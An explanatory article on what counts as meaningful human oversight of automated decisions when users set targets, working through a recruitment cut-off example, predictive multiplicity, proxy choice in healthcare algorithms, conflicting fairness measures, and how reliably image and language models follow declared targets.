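# Meaningful human oversight of automated decisions when users can set targets

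## Automated decisions and the points at which a person can act

An automated decision is a conclusion about a person or case that a computer system reaches and that takes effect, with or without human review. For example, a bank's software declines a loan application, or a ride-hailing platform suspends a driver. Many such systems let someone set a target, which is a statement of what the output should be, such as a minimum score, a mix of candidates or a goal for a software agent. The default is whatever the system does when no one sets a target. Regulators often require human oversight of automated decisions, which roughly means that someone supervises the system and can step in when it goes wrong. It is much less clear whether setting a target counts as oversight, partly because writers on the subject use the same few words for quite different arrangements.

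Automated decisions are usually contrasted with decision support, where the system supplies a score or recommendation and a person decides. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, separate four stages that people do not distinguish in everyday speech: prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. An estimate that an applicant would do well in a job is a prediction, and "Invite this applicant" is a recommendation. The decision is made when a person or system adopts the recommendation, and execution is sending the invitation email.

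Labelling a tool "decision support" does not reliably show who makes the decision. Many employers described their recruitment tools that way to Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). According to *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, from the legal blog Inside Privacy, the ICO's evidence suggested that people often had no meaningful involvement and that the tools were making the decisions. The key finding of the ICO's *Recruitment rewired* (2026) was that many employers who automate recruitment are probably relying on decisions that no human meaningfully shapes. The ICO's draft guidance, as summarised in the law firm Wiggin's *Automated decision making*, interprets "decision" broadly as a conclusion or outcome reached, but the law's safeguards apply only when further conditions are met.

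### A recruiter and 1,000 applicants

Suppose a company advertises a job and 1,000 people apply. The company's screening tool scores each applicant from 0 to 100. A recruiter sets the weights at 50 per cent for a skills test, 30 per cent for relevant experience and 20 per cent for a recorded video interview, then sets a cut-off of 70. The tool processes all 1,000 applications overnight. Applicants who reach the cut-off go on to meet a person, and the rest get a rejection email.

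One applicant scores 80 on the skills test, 70 for experience and 40 for the interview. The weighted total is 40 + 21 + 8 = 69, and the applicant is rejected by one point. If the interview score was low because the software garbled the transcript, and a clean transcript would have earned 60, the total should have been 73.

This sort of fault is realistic. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a hiring tool that transcribes recorded interviews and rates each applicant's fit from 0 to 100 per cent. Poor audio makes the transcripts less accurate, especially for applicants whose first language is not English, and this can lower their ratings. In that example, a hiring manager uses the ratings to choose whom to invite and can ignore them. In the version here, the cut-off is applied automatically. Products already on sale have more basic problems too. Privacy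 International tested two AI recruitment platforms and reported in *Humanless Resources?* (July 2026) that the same algorithm gave identical CVs different scores on different attempts. An applicant near the cut-off could therefore pass on one run and fail on the next.

### The people involved

Two of the roles in this story are organisations. The provider, here the software company, develops the system or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market. The deployer, here the employer, uses it under its own authority. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, borrow both terms from the European Union's AI Act and find them useful outside it.

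The recruiter is the target-setter, the person who states the target. An overseer is a person whose job is to watch the system and intervene when it goes wrong. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) points out that a system's operator may be only a user, with other people responsible for oversight. Gaube and colleagues separate the two roles more strictly. They define oversight as deliberate, meaning that an organisation must designate and train people for it. Under that definition, typing in "70" did not make the recruiter an overseer.

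The recruiter can still be an overseer, since one person can fill several roles. In the hiring case that Gaube and colleagues describe, the hiring manager uses the tool and must also judge whether its rating of each applicant is fit to use, helped by warnings about audio quality and transcription errors. A technician watches for shifts in the ratings of whole groups, and compliance officers judge whether reported problems amount to unfairness. Writing down this arrangement showed that each of the two designated overseers might leave the job to the other.

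The last person to consider is the one affected by the decision, in this case the applicant. Sometimes the affected person also sets the target, as when a driver chooses how sensitive the car's emergency braking should be, though pedestrians have a stake in that setting too. In recruitment they are different people. The recruiter wants a shortlist of manageable length by Friday. The applicant who scored 69 wants a correct score, but cannot see the weights and has no way to intervene. A setting that gives the recruiter more control doesn't help the applicant unless someone uses it on the applicant's behalf.

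### Five places to act

A person can influence an automated decision at several points between the drawing board and the complaint file.

| Point | Who usually acts | What the person can change | In the recruitment case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing the system | Provider | What the system measures and which settings it offers | Choosing how to score video interviews |
| Setting a target | Target-setter | The rule for every case in the run | Fixing the weights and the cut-off of 70 |
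| Approving a case | An employee of the deployer | One decision, before it takes effect | Signing off each rejection |
| Watching and stopping | Overseer | A decision in progress, or the whole run | Halting the emails after a transcript warning |
| Reviewing afterwards | Overseer or auditor | Future decisions, and past ones where reversal is possible | Comparing pass rates between groups a month later |

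The points at which a person can act differ in how many applicants the person affects and what the person sees. A designer or target-setter affects every applicant but may never look at one. Someone approving cases sees individuals and could catch the 69 if the transcript is on the screen, but will have trouble seeing a pattern across hundreds of files. A later review is good for finding patterns, but it may come after the company has filled the job, when it is little use to the applicant even if it improves the next round.

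### In, on and over the loop

People who write about oversight mostly describe these positions with a metaphor from control engineering, the loop, in which a system acts, something observes the result, and the observation guides the next action. The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), from Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), distinguishes three arrangements. A human is in the loop when no decision can go ahead without an affirmative human act, for example when software suggests diagnoses and a doctor chooses. A human is on the loop when they monitor the system and can take over, and out of the loop when nobody can override the execution of a decision. The ride-hailing company Grab chose to keep humans out of the loop when matching drivers to trips, because it makes over 5,000 allocations a minute and a poor match seldom endangers anyone.

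The PDPC and Darapaneni and colleagues define "over the loop" differently. The PDPC treats it as another name for "on the loop" and includes adjusting parameters while the system runs, as a driver does when changing a satnav route to avoid congestion. It also classifies as "over the loop" a case similar to the recruiter's. Suade Labs, which sells regulatory software to financial institutions, tunes its model to favour false positives over false negatives, but made the balance adjustable after finding that some users preferred the reverse. For Darapaneni and colleagues, being on the loop means monitoring the system and intervening in exceptions, while being over it means setting objectives and reviewing aggregate results, so that harm to individuals is noticed late. A recruiter who sets a cut-off and goes home is plausibly over the loop in their sense, but only partly meets the PDPC's definition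 because nobody is standing by to take over.

European guidance from 2019 adds "human-in-command", which *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) explains as a human holding ultimate authority over the system. The paper describes being in the loop as giving real-time feedback to guide or correct outputs. This is looser than the PDPC's requirement that nothing happen unless a human acts.

Some of this confusion comes from the history of the phrase "human in the loop", which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces to separate lineages. In aviation the human prevents unintended harm, in the debate over autonomous weapons the human authorises consequential actions, and in machine learning the human's responses help to train the model. Baum and Laux point out that people use the phrase both for an annotator who labels training data whenever a learning system requests it and for a manager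 who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. Labelling stops without the annotator, but hiring continues as before without the manager.

### From levels of automation to gates and switches

In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. They focused on supervisory control, in which a person instructs a machine that can act alone for short periods, monitors it, and steps in as needed. With an experimental arm at MIT in those years, the operator set the target and could also interrupt the machine. The operator could store a routine for unscrewing a nut, including a force threshold for telling whether the nut had come free, and could take back control during the routine by pulling the control stick or pressing a stop button.

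Sheridan and Verplank's scale of automation has ten levels, from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the human. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, applied such levels separately to four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A CV-screening tool might therefore automate most of the analysis but leave nearly all the action to a recruiter. They also stressed that automation changes what people do and does not simply replace them, so such a tool changes the kind of work the recruiter does as well as the amount.

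At level 5 of the scale, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, it carries out its suggestion unless the human vetoes it within a limited time. Baum and Laux argue that this is a change in kind, although the scale treats it as one more small step towards automation, and they base their account of human involvement on this distinction.

They distinguish two causal roles a person can have in a decision. The role is constitutive when the process cannot produce a decision without the person's contribution, and corrective when the process produces decisions by default but the person can prevent, modify or override them. They call a constitutive role a gate and a corrective role a switch, and propose reserving "in the loop" for gates and "on the loop" for switches.

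Suppose there are two versions of the screening tool. One prepares rejection emails and holds each one until the recruiter approves it. The other sends them after 24 hours unless the recruiter blocks them. The recruiter may look at the same screen and read the same files in both. But if the recruiter falls ill, the approval tool keeps holding the emails and the applicants wait, while the veto tool sends a rejection to everyone below 70 by the following evening, including the applicant with the garbled transcript.

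Some cases look awkward but are clear under the test. A compulsory sign-off is a gate even if the employee clicks through it routinely. Someone who watches a veto window and deliberately lets a correct rejection pass has not caused that rejection, but Baum and Laux do not count the watching as idle, because the person would have vetoed a faulty one. A recruiter who reviews a whole batch at the end of the day, before any email is sent, still has the power to correct those decisions. The length of the delay does not matter as long as the person can intervene before the decision takes effect.

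Gates are not necessarily safer. Reading 1,000 files at one minute each takes nearly 17 hours, and a recruiter facing that queue may start approving without reading. Baum and Laux therefore reserve the term "human overseer" for someone who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to monitor consciously and to intervene in ways that substantially reduce risks. Someone who approves every case without reviewing it is not overseeing anything, even though the process requires their approval. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a study of people doing oversight work, adopts both the distinction and this conclusion.

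A switch can also give a person no real control. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) do not count mere observers as providing effective oversight, nor people who have only "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a chance to object in a workplace that routinely ignores objections. A 24-hour veto window over a weekend when nobody is on duty would also be a pseudo-option.

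Baum and Laux go further and hold that oversight is always corrective, so approving decisions never in itself makes someone an overseer. This is partly a choice of terminology. An approver who reads every file and refuses to approve bad rejections is surely protecting applicants, but Baum and Laux would say that this person holds two roles at once. They also warn that running a process makes it harder to keep a critical distance from it. The PDPC, by contrast, counts approval as oversight. Whichever view one takes, the causal test still establishes what happens to applicants when the human does nothing.

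### Where the recruiter stands

Setting a target fits neither category neatly, because its classification depends on the default and on where one draws the boundary of the process. Baum and Laux's car examples include both categories. A car that cannot choose its destination needs the driver's input, so the driver is a gate for that choice. A driver who adjusts the sensitivity of the emergency braking is correcting in advance a function that would run anyway. Baum and Laux call this "anticipatory" involvement, and whether such control can be enough is disputed. They also require that the person be able to inspect how the system behaves and revise the setting, and a choice that nobody can revisit counts as design.

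The same goes for the cut-off. If the tool comes with a default of 60, it would have sorted the applicants without the recruiter, and raising the figure to 70 corrects the result in advance. If the box is empty and the tool will not start until someone fills it, the tool cannot produce any result without the recruiter's number. Either way, the number matters a great deal to the people it excludes. In the first case, the recruiter's change excludes everyone who scored at least 60 but less than 70, but it does so by rule, without the recruiter having looked at any of them.

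By morning, the tool has applied the recruiter's weights and cut-off exactly, and the emails have gone out. The applicant with the garbled transcript has received a rejection that the recruiter never saw and would not have wanted if the score had been correct. Definitions of oversight point to different answers on whether the recruiter has overseen the 1,000 decisions. Sterz and colleagues list adjusting parameters to improve results among the ways an overseer can influence a system, alongside intervening during operation and reversing faulty decisions. Gaube and colleagues require someone to monitor the system's operation and output and to intervene when there is reason to.

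## What a target settles and what it leaves to the system

The recruiter entered three weights and a cut-off, and the tool used those four numbers to produce 1,000 outcomes. The kind of target determines how much of each outcome was the recruiter's doing. A simple check is to replace the system with another that meets the same target equally well and see whose outcome changes. If no outcome changes, the target settled every case; otherwise, something other than the target decided the cases that changed.

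### Rules, conditions on the whole set, and weights

A shop owner who accepts Visa and Mastercard but not American Express has in effect decided every case in advance. Anyone who knows the rule and can see the card knows whether the shop will take it, and a different make of card terminal would accept and refuse the same cards. "Reject anyone without a driving licence" is the same kind of target, as long as the application form records licences accurately. "Reject anyone who communicates poorly" is different because the system has to judge who communicates poorly, and two systems could judge differently.

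A condition on the whole set of outputs is much looser. Suppose the recruiter drops the cut-off and asks for a shortlist of 100. About 6 × 10¹³⁹ different shortlists can be drawn from the 1,000 applicants, and all of them satisfy the request. If 500 of the applicants are women and the recruiter wants exactly 50 women on the list, roughly one in twelve of those shortlists still qualifies. The recruiter has settled how many women get an interview but not which women. Even the number can be vague if nobody states how far the list may deviate from it. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026) found that research on image generators commonly leaves this tolerance unstated.

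With weights, the recruiter controls the formula but not the scores that go into it. Once the tool has scored an applicant's skills test, experience and interview, the weights and the cut-off fix the result as firmly as the card rule does. If the recruiter changed the weights from 50, 30 and 20 per cent to 60, 30 and 10, the applicant who failed with 69 would pass with 73, while someone with scores of 65, 70 and 85 would drop from 70.5 to 68.5 and fail. So the recruiter decides how far a good interview can make up for a weak test. But the software produces the interview score, and the formula uses that score even if it comes from a garbled transcript.

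An employer can also give the system only an objective, such as finding the applicants most likely to stay for two years, and let it work out the weights from past records. A recruiter using a language model can ask for the best candidates, and the model applies weights that nobody wrote down. According to *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026), it is unclear whether language models weigh factors such as pay, competence and working arrangements as recruiters would.

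A system's choice between candidates can depend on things unrelated to them, such as the order of their résumés. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) gave four language models pairs of résumés, and all four picked the stronger one more often when it came second. When it came first, two picked the weaker résumé more than half the time. A recruiter who asks for the stronger candidate probably hasn't thought about the order of the résumés.

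### Two models and 80 applicants

Suppose the employer wants a shortlist of 100 and will accept any model that gets at least 70 suitable people onto it. Two models, A and B, each shortlist 100 of the 1,000 applicants, and each list contains 70 suitable people. The lists share 60 names.

Both models meet the target. Whichever one the employer uses, the 60 people on both lists get an interview and the 860 on neither list get a rejection. For the other 80, 40 only on A's list and 40 only on B's, the outcome depends on which model the employer happened to use.

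At least 20 of the 80 people the models disagree about must be suitable, because even if all 60 shared names are suitable, each list must include ten more suitable people among its other 40. If only 50 of the shared names are suitable, then 40 of the 80 are. Each model classifies exactly 40 of the 80 correctly, so accuracy gives the employer no reason to prefer either. The 80 are only 8 per cent of all applicants, but 40 of the 100 people on A's list would lose their place under B.

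Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun, 2019) defines it as competing models performing almost equally well but making conflicting predictions. The paper measures it against a baseline model, using discrepancy and ambiguity. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change by switching to any one competing model. Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction at least one competing model would reverse. With A as the baseline and B as the only competitor, both measures are 8 per cent. If a model C also meets the target, with the same 60 shared names and 40 new ones, discrepancy stays at 8 per cent but ambiguity rises to 12 per cent, because the predictions for 120 people now depend on which model is chosen.

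Real data can give much larger figures. Marx and colleagues fitted simple models to records of criminal defendants whom COMPAS, a commercial tool, had scored for their likelihood of reoffending. A model only 1 per cent less accurate than the best one reversed the predictions for over 17 per cent of people. The prediction for 44 per cent of people depended on the choice of model.

Better models reduce multiplicity, in which similarly accurate models make different predictions about the same person. When two models disagree about a yes-or-no prediction, one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate can't exceed the sum of their error rates. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found that in medical tasks, models with more capacity were more accurate and showed less multiplicity.

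Comparing two models also understates how much freedom the target leaves. *Allocation Multiplicity* (Jain, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counts the equally good selections directly. A list with exactly 70 suitable people contains 70 of the suitable applicants and 30 of the rest, so the number of possible lists is the number of ways to choose the 70 multiplied by the number of ways to choose the 30. If 200 of the 1,000 applicants are suitable, there are more than 10¹⁰⁹ such lists.

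Real models produce only a narrow part of that range, because they learn from similar data and their users normally select the people with the highest scores. Jain and colleagues tested this by simulating admissions to a hospital care programme. Two selections made by equally good models agreed on about 95 per cent of patients, compared with about 75 per cent for two drawn from all equally good selections. Between 10 and 30 per cent of qualified patients, depending on how the models were generated, did not get a place under any model.

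For applicants, then, agreement between models can be worse than disagreement. Someone rejected by model A may still be accepted by an employer that uses model B. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models make many of the same mistakes, which could shut the same people out of one job after another.

Researchers disagree about whether choosing one good model over another is arbitrary. Marx and colleagues argue that people whose predictions depend on the choice should have a say in it and be able to contest the result. Jain and colleagues reply that a model is not arbitrary if it serves the decision-maker's purposes, though relying on it may be unfair for other reasons, such as its repeated use at scale. Their defense of the choice seems right from the recruiter's side, since A delivers what the recruiter asked for, but it is a weak answer to a suitable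 applicant who appears only on B's list.

A partial lottery would make chance explicit. In one version that Jain and colleagues tested, an employer with 100 places would give 75 to the highest scorers and choose the other 25 people at random from the next 50. In their hospital simulations, this selected about as many qualified people as taking the top 100 scorers.

### When disagreement reaches the applicant

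Models can disagree without changing anyone's outcome if a person makes the final decision. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at a selective US university, where admissions officers reviewed 19,545 applications. Each application came with a score from 1 to 10 predicting the applicant's chance of admission. The score came from one of two similarly accurate models, chosen at random, which differed only in the years of past admissions used to train them. The models gave different scores to 73.2 per cent of applicants.

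Where the scores differed, showing the higher one raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The margin of error still allows for an effect of about one point, which would matter because only about 4 per cent of these applicants got in.

The small effect is plausible because the university's officers judged each application as a whole, including essays and recommendation letters, and no score automatically admitted or eliminated anyone. The recruiter's tool has no such review, so if switching models lowers an applicant's score from 71 to 69, the applicant is rejected.

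### Predicting cost in place of illness

Both models in the recruitment example are meant to find "suitable" applicants, but an employer has to define suitability as something a computer can predict. *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a sales job, for which an employer could choose annual sales, how well the person works with others, or whether customers enjoy dealing with them. Each of these is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the employer wants. A system can predict its proxy accurately and still fail to serve the employer's purpose.

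The best-known case comes from American healthcare, where health systems used commercial algorithms to find patients with complex needs for programmes offering extra nursing attention and appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients in the top 3 per cent of risk scores for enrolment. It referred others above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether they would benefit.

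The manufacturer had trained the algorithm to predict medical spending. This was a reasonable choice, since sicker patients generally cost more, cost data are easy to obtain, and one aim of the programme was to save money. The algorithm's cost predictions were also roughly accurate for both Black and White patients. At the median risk score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and White patients $4,995.

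But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport and competing demands from work, and to the way the health system treats Black patients. An algorithm that predicts spending therefore scores a sick patient who gets little care as if they were healthy. At the threshold for automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8. When the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the gap in health closed, the Black share of the group above the threshold rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

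They then trained new models on the same hospital's data, changing only what the models predicted. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7 per cent when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The second model was worse at identifying high-cost patients, as its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1 per cent of all costs, compared with 16.5 per cent for the first model's.

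Doctors' review corrected little of this. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. The share would have been 18.3 per cent if patients with similar scores had been picked at random, and 26.9 per cent if those with the most predicted illnesses had been picked at each level of score. The admissions officers seem to have disregarded isolated wrong scores, but here the error affected the whole ranking.

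The hospital could set thresholds, but these applied to a ranking by cost. Lowering the automatic threshold from the 97th to the 95th percentile would have enrolled more people without changing how they were ranked.

Watson-Daniels and colleagues later used a public version of the same data to compare the effects of choosing a proxy and choosing a model. For any single proxy, switching between nearly equally good models could change the selection of about 1 to 2 per cent of patients. Changing the weights on predictions of total cost, avoidable cost and chronic illness could change it for nearly 5 per cent. So whoever chooses the proxies and their weights may have more influence over who is selected than whoever chooses the model. Even so, when the programme took the top 10 per cent of patients, more than half of those selected kept their places under every possible weighting.

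Cost is still used as a proxy. A trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, uses predicted costs to identify 500 patients a month for a care programme. Decentrialz's *Evaluation of AI Cost Prediction Model to Enroll Patients* lists the trial as recruiting.

### Fairness targets that conflict

An organisation that has chosen a proxy may also want the system to treat two groups equally. It can state that target in several reasonable ways, and these can be incompatible.

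The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Among people who did not go on to reoffend, it rated Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as White defendants. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups, since about the same proportion of those with the rating went on to reoffend. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both sides could be right about the numbers, using an identity that holds within any group:

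FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

- p is the base rate, the proportion of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the proportion of people rated high-risk who do reoffend.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the proportion of people who do not reoffend whom the tool still rates high-risk.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the proportion of people who do reoffend whom the tool rates low-risk.

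Suppose PPV is 0.7 and FNR is 0.3 in two groups of 1,000 people. In the group with a base rate of 0.2, 200 people reoffend and the tool flags 140 of them. Those 140 are 70 per cent of everyone it flags, so it flags 200 people in all, including 60 who do not reoffend. Since 800 people in the group do not reoffend, the false positive rate is 60/800, or 0.075.

In the group with a base rate of 0.4, 400 people reoffend and 600 do not. The tool flags 400 people in this group, of whom 280 reoffend and 120 do not, so the false positive rate is 120/600, or 0.20. The tool is equally reliable in both groups by Northpointe's measure, but someone who will not reoffend is more than two and a half times as likely to get a high-risk rating in the group with the higher base rate.

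If someone insists on equal false positive rates, another figure has to differ between the groups. The table keeps the first group's results fixed and shows the options for the group with a base rate of 0.4.

| Figures kept equal | Figure that must differ in the second group |
|---|---|
| PPV at 0.7 and FNR at 0.3 | FPR is 0.20, compared with 0.075 |
| PPV at 0.7 and FPR at 0.075 | FNR is 0.74, compared with 0.3 |
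| FNR at 0.3 and FPR at 0.075 | PPV is 0.86, compared with 0.7 |

In the second row, the tool misses nearly three-quarters of the people in that group who reoffend. In the third, the meaning of a high-risk rating depends on the group. No redesign can make all three figures equal unless the base rates are equal or the tool never flags anyone wrongly. In the COMPAS data, the recorded base rates were 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for White defendants, so equally reliable ratings made some imbalance unavoidable.

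The arithmetic is the same in recruitment, but a "positive" now benefits the applicant. A false positive is an unsuitable person who gets an interview, and a false negative is a suitable person who is rejected. Chouldechova regards statistical parity, or selecting the same proportion of each group, as well suited to employment, but it too can conflict with other targets. Suppose 20 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of another are suitable, and the employer shortlists 200 people from each group of 1,000. If 70 per cent of each shortlist is suitable, the employer rejects 60 of the 200 suitable people in the first group (30 per cent) and 260 of the 400 in the second (65 per cent). These base rates also depend on how the employer measured suitability, so a biased proxy would distort the comparison.

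### Choosing which error to accept

A target-setter who cannot determine every outcome still decides the balance between missed cases and false alarms. Chouldechova cites estimates that failing to identify a reoffender costs from 2.6 to upwards of 15 times as much as a false alarm. If a score is a reliable probability, and a missed case costs r times as much as a false alarm, the expected cost is lowest when the system flags everyone whose probability is above 1/(1 + r). That cut-off is about 28 per cent when r is 2.6 and about 6 per cent when r is 15. Setting a cut-off therefore implies a view about how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one missed case, even if the person who sets it has never considered the question.

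The recruiter's cut-off of 70 works in much the same way, although the score is not a probability. If the recruiter lowered it to 60, the employer would spend more time interviewing unsuitable people but reject fewer suitable ones. Suitable people who are rejected lose the chance of a job, and the employer may never learn of the mistake. The recruiter decides how to balance these two kinds of error. Which suitable applicants are rejected still depends on the scores, and another model that met the target equally well might have rejected different people.

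## Whether the output matches the target

The recruiter's tool followed the cut-off exactly because it only had to compare a score with 70. Many newer systems accept targets in ordinary words, such as "a balanced mix of people" or "fewer violent films", and their output may not match the request. Steerability is how reliably a system's output follows the user's stated target. Measured steerability varies widely and depends considerably on how much of the target the model has to interpret.

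### Declaring a mix of people

Someone who asks an image generator for "a doctor" and says nothing else gets the default doctor, who usually has light skin. Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, built a system that lets the user declare a demographic mix first. It works as follows:

1. The user chooses a target, such as equal shares for every group, the actual mix of doctors in the United States, or figures of their own.
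2. A language model (GPT-4o in the experiments) writes a version of the prompt for each group. If the target depends on population statistics, the model also supplies these, with sources and a confidence score.
3. Software allocates the images in proportion. If a group's share is 30 per cent and the batch is 50 images, that group's prompt produces 15 of them.
4. Once the generator has made the images, another program finds each face and estimates its skin tone, so that the observed mix can be compared with a target.

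For most results, Nizam and Davis grouped skin tones into light, medium and dark. They measured the mismatch with what they call the alignment error:

Alignment error = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the observed share of group i and qᵢ is its target share. Suppose the target is a third for each skin tone, and the images are 0.5 light, 0.3 medium and 0.2 dark. The differences are 0.167, −0.033 and −0.133. Their squares are 0.028, 0.001 and 0.018, which add up to 0.047. A perfect match scores 0, and a batch with only one skin tone scores 0.667. The score doesn't depend on which group is under-represented, so 0.2 light, 0.3 medium and 0.5 dark would also score 0.047.

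The study used 36 prompts. Thirty were occupations, such as judge and janitor, and six were descriptions, such as "a person suspected of a crime". The main set contains 6,600 images, all from Realistic Vision, a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Each occupation had 50 images from the plain prompt and 50 under each of three targets: equal shares, a moderate skew and a heavy skew. Nizam and Davis then repeated the equal-shares test on SDXL Turbo, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and DALL-E 2.

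On the main model, the average error across occupations fell from 0.129 to 0.030. The change was largest for high-status jobs. By default, 69 per cent of the images for these jobs fell into the second-lightest of six skin types and under 2 per cent into the two darkest. Under the equal-shares target, 27 per cent fell into the second-lightest type and 30 per cent into the two darkest.

An error of 0.129 could come from shares of about 59, 33 and 8 per cent, and an error of 0.030 from shares of about 46, 33 and 21 per cent. So even with an error of 0.030, one group can appear more than twice as often as another. Nizam and Davis don't say how small the error must be, so users have to judge whether the output is close enough. Smith and colleagues call this "target fairness", and use "threshold fairness" only for work that also states how large a deviation is acceptable. They cite an audit that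 used a band of plus or minus 5 per cent around US workforce figures and found that only 8 of 43 occupations fell within it.

The average error also fell on the other models, from 0.147 to 0.013 on SDXL Turbo, from 0.039 to 0.012 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 0.029 to 0.007 on DALL-E 2. For DALL-E 2, however, the paper's percentage reductions for each group of occupations do not follow from the error values it reports.

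| DALL-E 2, by status of occupation | Error before | Error after | Printed reduction | Recomputed reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.0371 | 0.0168 | 80.3% | 54.7% |
| Moderate | 0.0265 | 0.0029 | 64.2% | 89.1% |
| Low | 0.0240 | 0.0002 | 82.1% | 99.2% |

The overall reduction of 77.3 per cent is correct. But the high-status occupations improved least, even though they seem from the printed percentages to have improved by four-fifths.

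The main model's results contain a second discrepancy. The printed default error for high-status occupations is 0.179, but if 69 per cent of the images share one light skin type and under 2 per cent are dark, the error cannot be lower than about 0.227. Correcting the printed figure would make the improvement larger, so the discrepancy doesn't threaten the main result.

### Labels, skin tones and overshooting

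A bigger problem is that the alignment error for occupations does not measure how far the output is from the user's declared target. Labour statistics count people by race or ethnicity, so the system's occupational targets and prompts use labels such as "White", "Black" and "Asian". Nizam and Davis measured skin tone instead, because nobody can reliably tell a person's race from a picture. Equal shares of the labels need not produce equal shares of light, medium and dark skin, since people with the same label vary in skin tone.

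Nizam and Davis acknowledge this and do not claim that matching one target guarantees matching the other. Their description of the method limits the alignment error to targets stated in skin tones, but their results also report it for occupations. The fall from 0.129 to 0.030 therefore shows that the images moved towards an even spread of skin tones, but it is unknown whether a user who asked for equal shares of the labels got them.

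The heavy-skew test shows how far the output can diverge from the target, which was 80 per cent Black, 10 per cent Indian, 5 per cent White and 5 per cent Asian. Of the 50 images, 43 had the darkest skin type and none had either of the two types next to it. Only 40 should have come from the prompt for a Black person, so at least three images made under another label also had the darkest type.

The six non-occupational prompts avoid the mismatch because their target is an equal share for each of the six skin types. For the prompts about crime, every type came within 2 percentage points of its 16.7 per cent target. Even this result depends on the measuring program, which can make errors because of lighting. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), an audit of two newer image generators, warns that studies using raw colour values can mistake lighting for skin tone.

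Image models also respond unevenly to descriptions of people. Nizam and Davis compared their system with EntiGen, an earlier method that changes the wording of the prompt but does not allocate images to groups. The target was for a third of the images to show dark skin, but between 77 and 93 per cent of EntiGen's did, depending on the status of the occupation. Its average error was 0.378, almost three times the error with no intervention.

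Nizam and Davis suggest that this happens because captions in the training data seldom mention light skin, which is already the default for high-status jobs, but do mention dark skin. Asking for dark skin then has a strong effect, while asking for light skin has little. Fair Diffusion, a method that adjusts the image during generation, had a similar problem in one direction. It beat their system on moderate-status jobs, with an error of 0.009 against 0.027, but on low-status jobs it raised the error from 0.087 to 0.170.

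Allocating the images in software limits the damage, because a strong response to one prompt cannot increase the number of images made from it. It fixes how many times the model receives each prompt, but the model still determines what each image looks like. Nizam and Davis therefore go too far in saying that this allocation ensures the target "regardless of the model's internal tendencies".

### Leaving the proportions to a language model

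Software allocation also avoids a weakness of language models, which are bad at giving answers in stated proportions. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to choose between A and B, with a 70 per cent chance of A. It chose A in all 200 attempts. When they swapped the percentages, its answer changed to B, so it was taking the instruction into account. It could also correctly give the split as 70 and 30 per cent when they asked for the whole distribution in one reply. A user who sets a target and checks the model's understanding by asking about it would therefore get a correct description, but the model's choices would still not match the target.

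Other tests found similar results. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026), 10 of 11 models failed every statistical check when they had to produce each sample in isolation. Asking for many answers at once helps a little but introduces another distortion. *Failure to Mix* (2025) asked five models for ten answers at a time, each with a 15 per cent chance of being "1". Random sampling would produce anywhere from zero to four or five "1"s. Most of the models gave exactly one "1" nearly every time, and one model gave no "1"s in 98.8 per cent of runs.

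Training can reduce the fault. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) rewarded a small model for outcomes it was producing too rarely and penalised it for those it was producing too often. Their method reduces the sum of squared differences between actual and target shares, the same quantity as the alignment error. For a coin that should land heads 0.5 per cent of the time, the model's probability of heads fell from 67.8 to 4.1 per cent, still about eight times the target. Larger models without this training did no better than the small one. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (November 2026) describes the problem as current.

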